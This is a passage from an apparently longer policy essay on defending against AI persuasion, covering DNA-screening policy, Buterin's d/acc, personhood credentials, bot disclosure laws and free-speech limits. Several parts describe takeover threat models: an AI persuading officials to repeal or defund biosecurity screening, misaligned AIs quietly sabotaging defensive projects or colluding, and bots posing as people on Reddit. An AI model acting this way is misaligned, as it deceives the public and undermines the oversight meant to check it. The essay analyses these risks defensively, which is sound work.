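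Now suppose the AI tries to persuade the legislature to repeal the screening requirement. It helps staff write accurate briefings about the policy's costs. Esvelt expects the policy to create a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, and that violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The legislators weigh these costs against an attack that has never happened and vote for a repeal, which DNA companies have no power to refuse.

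Every order now faces fewer checks, including the technician's. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80% of companies screen orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous order sent to a random company then gets through 28% of the time. If repeal led half of the screening companies to stop, that would rise to 64%. Repeal could also reduce screening abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Without the requirement, they would lose that reason to screen.

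As of late 2026, Congress has not passed a screening law, so an attacker would not need to persuade anyone to repeal one. NTI points out that a future administration can revise the White House's screening policy, that the policy calls for a review at least every four years, and that NIST will do its part only if funded. 王 reports that the government has not provided enough money. Persuading a few budget officials to leave out one item might therefore have much of the effect of a repeal. Screening can also stall without hostile persuasion, since the White House issued the policy 15 months after its own deadline.

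A chokepoint of this kind lasts only while enough people want it. Private organisations took the first steps towards screening after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Hopkins attributes screening's current momentum to security concerns in both parties, industry support for binding rules, and past biosecurity incidents. The researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) want screening to be mandatory. They would probably oppose an open attempt to repeal screening rules, but they might not notice if a budget left out the funding.

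Plans for strengthening the chokepoint can overlook this dependence. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 that include IFP's target for the share of companies that screen, continued cheap and easy access for legitimate customers, and 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A country could meet all of these goals and then lose that progress after the next election.

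### Making guards harder to remove

A supporter of the four-step argument can reply that institutions should guard lawful decisions too, starting by requiring two people to approve them. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of two officials, and the chances are independent, it persuades both only 1% of the time. But if both officials read the same AI's briefings, and the second is persuaded half the time when the first has been, it persuades both 5% of the time. Requiring a second approval therefore adds the most protection when the second official gets advice from a different source.

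Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, describes a stricter arrangement in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). Large-scale AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval every week. Any of the three could stop the chips by refusing, so an AI trying to keep running would have to persuade all of them. However, each approval would cover every such chip in the world or none. Refusing would therefore also stop a great deal of useful AI, which would give a persuader a strong and honest argument for signing.

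Delays can help because persuasion fades. In the British experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded after about ten months. If a legislature had to vote for a repeal twice, a year apart, much of the effect of a single conversation might be gone by the second vote, and opponents would have time to organise. The delay would help less against an adviser who spoke to the legislators every week.

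Rules that are hard to repeal would protect screening better than the present policy does. If Congress passed the bill described in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, an attacker would have to persuade Congress to repeal it. The gridlock that Hopkins sees as an obstacle to passing legislation would also make repeal harder.

But screening rules have to change as AI finds new ways to disguise dangerous sequences. NTI wants the Commerce Department to review them every two years, and each review is a chance to weaken them. Making a law hard to repeal can also preserve a mistake. If a legislature were persuaded to put an AI in charge of the power grid under such a law, later legislatures would struggle to undo it.

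AI persuasion may be too weak to capture an institution, since its effects fade and it has had no visible influence on elections. This evidence is a convincing reason not to expect AI to win an open fight over repealing DNA screening soon. It is less convincing for a budget item that few people are watching, or for officials who have relied on one adviser for years, because the experiments tested neither.

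Second approvals and waiting periods are themselves defences against persuasion. They are much cheaper than making a whole population harder to mislead, so supporters of strong guards are right that some of the money should go to them. But the need for them also shows that guarding physical acts is not enough.

### Buterin's defensive technology

Buterin has made one of the best-known cases for relying on defence, beginning with *My techno-optimism* (2023). His programme, "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), aims to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. It covers biological, physical, cyber and information defence, and it should keep people safe even if neither the people nor the AIs in charge are good.

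Buterin applied it to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI wins the trust of its developer and the American government, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument, but objects that everyone else's defences hardly improve in it. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, so a disease that each carrier would have passed to 15 people would die out. These are rough guesses, but he thinks that even a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

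Buterin thinks persuasion defences are still necessary when physical defences are in place. He says physical defences work only if local authorities that the AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking, and it does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

To meet the last condition, he wants people to get information from many separate sources and to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that scans messages on the user's phone, is an existing example. A person facing an extremely capable persuader would then have a slightly less capable AI to analyse what it said. He accepts that universal adoption is very difficult on a short timeline, and suggests that equipping politicians, civil servants and certain company employees first may be enough.

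Critics object that misaligned AIs would build these defences. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), abramdemski points out that AI would produce all the new defensive technology in the AI 2027 scenario, and that the best AIs would be allied with one another. They could fail to develop whatever would stop them, or make a poor version. Kokotajlo makes the same objection to the loyal analyser, since nobody in the scenario has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the closest rival company's AI is misaligned too.

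Tom Davidson, another commenter, is more hopeful. He suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Davidson also doubts that the AIs would stay allied, since one could expose the others in return for a reward, and people can use legal institutions to make their promises credible. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the ones that mattered, and that people would disagree about whether this was sinister. Lukas Finnveden supports offering deals to AIs but does not think they would reliably prevent a takeover.

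Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explains that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power stay the same, but if progress is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to resist. Davidson thinks six months would matter less, because an AI takeover and the physical infrastructure for it would take years.

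Cooperation among AIs threatens the analyser more directly than it threatens an air filter. Engineers can install air filters before anyone builds a dangerous AI and measure whether they remove particles. The analyser has to keep up with the persuader during the attack, and its users may have no independent way to tell whether it is helping them.

### Where strong guards are enough

The four-step argument holds when a persuaded person needs something that only a guard can supply, the guard can recognise the danger, and the attacker cannot change the guard's instructions in time. This is true of the technician who orders a virus, and of an employee whom an AI persuades to copy its weights, if the company's servers block staff from copying them. Money spent on the guards protects against these people no matter how convincing the AI was.

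Guarding physical action cannot replace persuasion defences when the persuaded person already has the authority the attacker wants, controls the guards' rules or budget, or only has to do nothing. More money for DNA screening will not stop a minister from cancelling a safety check, or make an official switch off an AI adviser they trust. An attacker with enough time can also weaken guards that would otherwise have stopped it. A terrorist who needs a pathogen this month has to get past the current rules, while an AI that advises a government can spend years persuading officials to relax them.

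## Personhood credentials and bot disclosure rules

Officials and voters often judge a proposal partly by how many people seem to support it, and AI can fake that support. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots sent nearly 18 million of the comments, using methods far cruder than today's AI.

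AI persuasion can be misused in several ways. One operator can create a fake crowd by posing as thousands of people, a machine can pose as a single person, such as a friend or a fellow patient, and an openly labelled chatbot can persuade its own user. A *personhood credential*, a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one, limits fake crowds. Disclosure rules, which require bots to identify themselves, address machines posing as a single person. Neither measure stops an openly labelled chatbot from persuading its user.

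### How a credential works

In the system Adler and colleagues describe, an *issuer*, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. Suppose Ana wants one to join a political forum. She must first show the issuer that she is a real person who has not enrolled before. The issuer can check her passport, scan her iris, or ask people it already trusts to vouch for her. Vouching is good evidence that Ana exists, but weaker evidence that she has not enrolled before, since two separate groups of friends could each vouch for her.

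Ana's phone then creates a pair of linked numbers, called a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the issuer, which adds it to a list of valid keys. The issuer can record that Ana has used her passport to enrol without recording which key is hers.

When Ana joins the forum, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching one of the keys on the list, without revealing which. It does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The phone also combines her credential with the forum's identity to calculate a code called a *nullifier*. If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same code and the forum recognises it. Another site would receive a different code, so the two sites could not compare codes to learn that they share a user, even with the issuer's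 help.

The forum can use these codes to allow one verified account per credential, or perhaps three. If it bans Ana, she can't come back under a new name with the same credential. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single issuer can decide who gets a credential, but this lets each person have more accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, someone who wanted 10,000 verified accounts would need credentials from at least 3,334 people.

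Revoking a credential is harder. If a thief takes Ana's phone, the issuer needs to cancel her key, but it can't tell which key is hers if it never recorded that. It could keep an encrypted record, which would reduce her privacy somewhat, or give her backup codes when she enrols. It could also make all credentials expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. If replacing a credential is too easy, people can report false losses to collect extra ones.

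### World ID and the European wallet

The largest system of this kind is World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its strongest check scans a person's iris with a device called the Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the company's own figure of about 17.9 million sign-ups by April 2026, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. About 1.1 million of them were in North America. Counts of app users exaggerate its reach, since in January the app had nearly 40 million users but only a little over 17 million verified people, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*.

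Companies are starting to use it. Tinder is extending a Japanese trial to the United States, so that users can show that a real person is behind their profile. In October 2026 World launched a version for financial services, but it named no bank among its partners, according to Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. A World ID check doesn't have to involve an iris scan. The app has two weaker levels, one based on an official document and the other on a selfie, according to Clubic's *World, de Sam Altman, veut protéger les réunions Zoom*.

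The European Union is building a potentially much larger system. Every member state must offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official documents, by 24 December 2026. A Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Reports disagree about which countries are ahead. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) names Italy, Greece and Denmark, while Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* names Italy, France and Finland and says Greece is still testing privately. Germany aims to launch its wallet in January 2027, and Sweden in 2028 at the earliest.

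The wallet lets people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without showing the rest of a document, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). That alone doesn't make it a personhood credential, because a forum that learns only that a visitor is an adult can't tell whether the same adult opened its last fifty accounts. To limit accounts per person, the forum would also need something like the nullifier. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on top of existing government documents, and the wallet could eventually make that possible across Europe.

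### Swarms of fake people

The case for limiting accounts has become stronger as AI has made fake people more convincing. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past conversations, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. Older bots could be spotted because they posted the same text at the same times. A swarm's members could join different communities, adapt to each one's slang, and appear to reach the same conclusion independently. People adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, so they would mistake this agreement for evidence.

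Past campaigns give little reason to expect large effects. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour limited such campaigns and that AI removes this limit. Their argument is a reasoned forecast, since they did not test an AI swarm on anyone, and they say the harms depend on how platforms are run.

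Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination, but they expect AI swarms to learn to imitate real grassroots movements. Personhood credentials don't depend on detecting that imitation, because a site only has to count people, however natural their posts look. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of who is posting among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, though they also call proof of humanity "no panacea".

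Personhood credentials limit accounts on social media, so they would not stop a swarm from publishing articles on websites for AI companies to collect as training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently for this purpose.

### Rented credentials and powerful issuers

Someone who never uses a political forum loses little by renting out the right to an account there. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. A credential should cost more, because each person has only a few. If renting one cost $20, for example, 5,000 accounts would cost $100,000, which a government could afford but a prankster could not. Banning accounts raises the cost, since the operator needs a new person for each replacement.

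A misaligned AI with devoted users might not have to pay for credentials, because it could ask those users to lend it theirs. There are also lawful ways to give an AI agent a credential, such as World's AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate theirs, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*. A credential therefore shows that an account is tied to a person, but not who or what writes its posts.

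Credentials can also exclude people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. A site could let them post without verification, but readers might dismiss whatever they wrote. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and people who fear surveillance may keep quiet even if the cryptography works. Sites can still track them in other ways, such as by recognising their browser.

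Users cannot easily check an issuer's privacy promises. Tools for Humanity told Fortune (2025) in June that it stored no biometric data. By then, Spain and Hong Kong had banned its scanning. DL News reports that in November Thailand ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and suspend its operations there.

The most dangerous failure would be an issuer giving credentials to people who don't exist. A corrupt issuer, or an AI that broke into an honest one, could create thousands of these valid credentials, and the privacy protections would make them hard to spot. A site that accepts ten issuers is only as strict as the most lax of them, just as an attacker needs only one careless DNA supplier. Accepting a single issuer would avoid this problem, but that issuer would then control who could take part. Alex Blania, who co-founded World with Altman and others, has said proof of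 humanity could become "the gate for almost any transaction on the internet". If World ID became that gate, it would belong to a project co-founded by Altman, who heads one of the leading AI companies. Adler and colleagues, who included OpenAI and Microsoft staff as lead authors, say their paper endorses no particular system.

### What disclosure laws require

Disclosure laws leave the number of accounts alone and require a machine to admit that it is one.

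| Law | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to mislead Californians about its being a bot in order to sell them something or influence their vote |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | AI companions must tell users they are not human at the start, and every three hours in a long conversation |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must identify themselves if a reasonable person could mistake them for human, and remind users they know to be minors every three hours |
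| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | August 2026 | People must be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and AI-made content must carry a machine-readable mark |

The European rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, is the broadest. It also covers deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed much of the Act to December 2027 or later, but the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that they left Article 50 largely untouched. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, they did give systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking what they generate. Data Protection Report (2026) found in July that most member states were not on track to set up the necessary authorities by the August deadline, so enforcement may lag.

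California's bot law is much narrower. An AI that befriends a laboratory technician, or poses as a worried citizen to get a safety budget cut, is neither selling anything nor seeking a vote. The companion laws cover longer relationships, but only with products that offer companionship. (Whether the American laws are compatible with free speech is a separate question.)

All these laws depend on operators complying or on someone detecting the bot. Marking AI-generated content helps less with text than with images. Adler and colleagues point out that watermarks are unreliable in short passages, and that users of some open models can delete the code that adds them. Marking also doesn't help with an AI that only reposts what people wrote, since it generates no content to mark.

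### The undisclosed bots on ChangeMyView

An experiment on Reddit showed how easily a bot can pass as a person. On the forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. Some bots claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Users found out only when the moderators told them in April 2025.

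The researchers reported in a draft, which they agreed not to publish after protests, that the bots earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. The comparison is rough, because nobody peer-reviewed the draft and the researchers did not assign posts at random to bots or humans. The second finding is more useful, because it means a forum can't rely on its members to enforce a disclosure rule.

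Credentials would have barely hindered the project. The moderators listed 13 accounts, and a small group could have verified that many with its own credentials and a few borrowed from friends. A bot label would have mattered more, at least for the invented life stories, because a reader who knows that a machine wrote "as a survivor" has no reason to give the claim any weight.

### Whether labels weaken persuasion

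Labeling a message as AI-written may barely reduce its persuasiveness if the argument does not depend on the writer's life story, and most arguments do not. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

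On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label did not significantly change this effect compared with the human label or no label, though nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Given the margin of error, the label could still have reduced the effect by up to about 1.7 points, or a little under a fifth. Among the groups compared, only older readers responded less to the message when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human had.

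Other studies have found that labels somewhat reduce AI's credibility. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. But those ratings measured how persuasive people found the arguments, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether arguments changed people's minds.

Their experiment also favoured AI in some ways. It used one short, evidence-based message on each of four topics that few people felt strongly about, and the label called the AI an expert. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to reduce persuasion more when a message sounds personal. If so, labels would help more against a bot posing as a friend or a survivor than against the steady supply of factual claims that was most persuasive in the British experiments.

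Users of an openly labelled chatbot already know that it is a machine, and some become attached to it anyway. A reminder every three hours gives them no new information. It may still interrupt a long conversation or help a confused child, which are reasonable aims for a law about companions, but there is no good evidence that it makes the chatbot's arguments less effective.

### Where credentials work as a chokepoint

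Personhood credentials work best where the number of people taking part matters. A government agency that collects public comments controls the only official way to submit one, so it can use credentials to enforce a limit of one comment per person. People could still rent out their credentials or submit text that an AI wrote for them, but bots could not pose as 18 million citizens. Petitions, online polls and product reviews are similar.

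Social media platforms are a partial chokepoint at best, because persuaders can reach people elsewhere. Platforms also have a reason not to check accounts too carefully. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising. World ID and the European wallet do not yet reach enough people for a large platform to exclude everyone else.

A public funder should therefore start with official consultations, where one agency can introduce credentials without waiting for a whole society to adopt them. It should also fund more than one way to enrol. Disclosure laws are worth having as a defence against impersonation. Neither measure should count as protection against an AI adviser in a ministry, which needs only one account and is openly an AI.

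## Free-speech law as a limit on persuasion chokepoints

Congress could require every American company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders, and the First Amendment, which stops US governments from restricting free speech, would cause little trouble. If Congress made chatbot companies screen their models' arguments, somebody would sue almost at once and probably win.

Screening DNA orders regulates a sale. A customer who is refused a molecule can still read about the pathogen and discuss it. A law against publishing pathogens' genetic sequences would be harder to defend, because a published sequence is information. Screening arguments blocks the arguments themselves, and it gives both speakers and listeners grounds to sue, because the Constitution protects people who want to hear something as well as those who want to say it.

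These limits apply only to governments. A company can label its bots, ask users to prove they are people or make its model less persuasive without breaching the First Amendment. The limits become a problem when some companies refuse and a government wants to force them.

### The tests American courts use

A law that applies to speech because of its topic or message is *content-based*, and courts review it under *strict scrutiny*. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Most laws fail this test. A *content-neutral* law, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces the easier test of *intermediate scrutiny*. The government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

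Courts apply other rules to laws that compel speech. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no legal fees" for unsuccessful cases to add that clients might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, a state can require advertisers to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own services if the disclosure helps prevent deception and isn't too burdensome. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court refused to extend that rule to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres tell clients about state-funded abortions.

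The Court also protects anonymous speech. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), it sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The right to receive information goes back to Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court did so to protect Americans who wanted to read the mail, regardless of its foreign authors' rights.

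Four designs for a persuasion chokepoint would probably fare as follows under free-speech law. These predictions are based partly on cases that did not involve AI.

| Design | Likely test | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on persuasive AI content | Strict scrutiny | Fails, except for narrow bans such as one on false voting dates |
| Duty to label bots | The Zauderer rule for bots that sell things, perhaps strict scrutiny for political ones | Survives for sales, uncertain for politics |
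| Duty to prove personhood | At least intermediate scrutiny | Survives for official consultations, probably fails for all social media |
| Liability for fraud or impersonation | Long-standing exceptions to free speech | Survives if somebody relied on the lie and it hurt them |

### Why a ban would probably fail

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers, recounts what followed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on 17 September signed AB 2839, a ban on "materially deceptive" AI content about elections. Kohls sued within minutes, and a judge blocked the law 15 days later.

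In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest, and mentioned the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay home. But the law covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, and it let almost anyone who received the content sue. California had also not shown that fact-checking, public education or existing defamation laws would fail. Mendez suggested that a narrower law might be acceptable, such as one limited to false statements about when and where to vote.

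Other courts have ruled similarly. In January 2026, a judge struck down Hawaii's ban on deceptive election media (The Washington Times, 2026). In September, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against one political group's ads (Lutey, 2026).

California's companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block election deepfakes. Mendez rejected it without deciding the free-speech question, according to Colorado Politics' *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* (2025). He relied instead on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California's appeal was still pending in July 2026. In Minnesota, by contrast, a judge held that Section 230 does not override the state's law against sharing election deepfakes, but also left the free-speech claim undecided, according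 to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

All these laws targeted fakes, which are much easier to define than persuasive content. The AI in the British experiments persuaded people by rapidly supplying factual claims, and a state that cannot ban a faked video of a candidate can hardly ban those claims. Nor can it ban a claim just because it is a deliberate lie, since the Supreme Court held in United States v. Alvarez (2012) that the First Amendment protects some lies that cause no concrete harm.

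Mendez's reasoning depends on other remedies being available. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the fact-checks that users write on X, and to X's chatbot Grok. Community Notes cannot be added to a private conversation between an official and an AI adviser, and Grok is itself an AI whose owner could have reasons to persuade people. The state has to prove that milder remedies fail, so trials showing that fact-checking does not work in private conversations could help a future law survive.

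### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

A state could try to avoid these tests by arguing that AI output isn't speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", but the Free Speech Center reports that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

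The Supreme Court has come closest to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms could remove posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that platforms get First Amendment protection when they "create expressive products" (quoted by the legal scholar Kosseff). Justice Amy Coney Barrett added in a concurrence, reprinted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that this protection covers an algorithm carrying out people's decision to exclude a message. She left open whether it also covers an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

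In August 2026, California judge Edward Davila refused to block a state law limiting personalised feeds for children, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. He compared such feeds to a mirror that reflects the user's interests and expresses nothing on the platform's behalf. States may therefore have more freedom to regulate how a feed works than to regulate the posts in it.

Barrett's doubt would apply well to a misaligned model, because no human chose the goal behind its arguments, so its developer would have a weak claim to be the speaker. But Lamont protected readers' right to receive foreign propaganda without relying on its authors' rights, and users attached to a chatbot could claim the same right to keep hearing from it.

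### Labels and proof of personhood

A law requiring bots that sell things to label themselves should survive a free-speech challenge, because "this is an AI" is short, factual and hard to dispute. The same requirement for bots that seek votes is less certain to survive. Mendez applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839's disclaimer requirement for AI parody, under which the disclaimer would often have filled the whole screen. A one-line notice on a bot that poses as a voter would be a much smaller burden. It would not spoil a parody, and it would reveal that a machine was writing without revealing who ran it.

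Montana's law allowed deepfakes that carried a clear disclosure. Lutey quotes Matt Monforton, a lawyer for the challengers, who said the real purpose was to make using AI more trouble than it was worth. If labels barely weaken a message, as Gallegos and colleagues found, they do speakers little harm, but a state also achieves less by requiring them.

Arizona has chosen a milder rule, which The National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) recommends as a model. The rule requires disclosure only in the 90 days before an election, exempts satire, and fines violators $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. Ignoring it for the full 90 days would cost $2,025, a small sum for most campaigns.

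Requiring proof of personhood on all social media would be harder to defend, because it would stop real people without the right documents from discussing politics, which they have a right to do. Supporters could argue that such a law applies regardless of what people post, and cite Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law making visitors to pornographic sites prove their age. But the Court reasoned that the age check burdened adults only incidentally, because children have no right to see that material.

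A credential that hides its holder's identity does less damage to anonymity than Ohio's rule on leaflets did. But the Court in Lamont thought that having to return a postcard was enough to deter readers, and enrolling with an issuer requires more than that. An official consultation is different because the government runs it. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Constitution does not give anyone a right to make officials listen, so an agency could probably limit comments to one per person, as long as people without documents had another way to enrol.

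### Fraud, impersonation and suits against developers

Laws against fraud are the safest of the four designs because they punish a particular harm. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocalls, received a $6 million federal fine for falsifying the caller ID, but a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The fine depended on a false phone number, which is much easier to prove than a message's effect on voters.

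These laws do little about subtle persuasion. They generally take effect only after the harm, and only if a victim notices the lie and somebody can identify the liar. An AI adviser that gives a ministry sound reasons for each transfer of authority does not commit fraud.

People can also sue the developer. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), cites a count of nearly 100 such suits. FIRE compares them to a case about two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after trusting a guidebook. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of such suits would discourage authors. FIRE fears that broad liability would likewise make developers withhold useful advice. Courts are still considering the argument. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*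 describes one suit, which claims that ChatGPT helped to plan a mass shooting.

A government has much more freedom over its own tools. It can refuse to buy an AI adviser or require its officials to consult a second one, because choosing its own sources of advice doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

### Europe's balancing approach

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to give and receive information, but it allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety or protecting other people's rights. Judges weigh the restriction against its purpose. In Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom (2013), the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold a British ban on political advertising on television and radio, which an American court would almost certainly have struck down.

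The European approach has limits too. In Salov v. Ukraine (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man Ukraine had convicted for distributing a forged newspaper that reported a presidential candidate's death.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws above. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if these techniques distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

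A regulator would have to prove the use of the technique, its effect on the decision and the harm. Accurate arguments fall outside the ban, however persuasive they are. Given Akbulut and colleagues' results, showing that a product used the technique may do little to prove that it affected anyone's decision. The ban is most useful against crude products, such as a companion app that frightens lonely users into spending money.

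The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their service could harm elections and public debate, reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about which accounts were genuine. The law is better suited to platforms that spread users' posts than to private conversations with a chatbot.

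### Who would control the controls

Civil-liberties groups argue that these limits are themselves a defence. An office that could decide which arguments are manipulative would be a chokepoint for public debate, and an attacker who captured it could silence critics lawfully. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues for treating AI output as speech because the alternative is to let the government choose what AI may say. FIRE makes a similar case in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*. From July 2027, the law will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from giving minors "excessive praise or flattery", and FIRE objects that nobody can say how much praise is excessive.

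AB 2839 shows how a law against deception can favour those in power. As *Kohls v. Bonta* points out, it punished fakes that undermined confidence in an election's outcome but not those that increased it. The law would have allowed a forged video that made a rigged count look honest.

Claims of manipulation can also overturn a vote. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court cancelled a presidential election after the first round, citing intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate. Whether or not the court was right, an AI that could persuade a few intelligence officials might be able to get an election cancelled in the same way.

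Officials may be able to get platforms to remove speech without a law. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not use threats to make others suppress speech, but pressure applied in private is hard to prove. A month later, the Court decided Murthy v. Missouri, in which two states and five individuals complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The plaintiffs lost because they could not connect particular removals closely enough to official pressure.

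The argument from capture is a good reason to reject a general power to ban persuasive content, but a weaker reason to leave AI companies unregulated, because the First Amendment does not stop a company from tilting what its chatbot tells hundreds of millions of people. Moody may even protect some of the company's choices. Ownership rules are one possible response. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. But the Court relied on the danger to users' data and did not decide whether the fear of covert influence would have been enough to justify the law.

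Another option is disclosure by the companies themselves. California requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, and xAI, the maker of Grok, has challenged the law. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that appeals judges seemed sceptical of the challenge in November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure rules on drug prices and climate change. In 2024 the same court had ruled against a California law that made platforms report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. A duty to publish facts about a model, such as the results of a standard persuasion test, therefore has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than a duty to explain which opinions the company considers harmful.

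## Prebunking and media literacy at population scale

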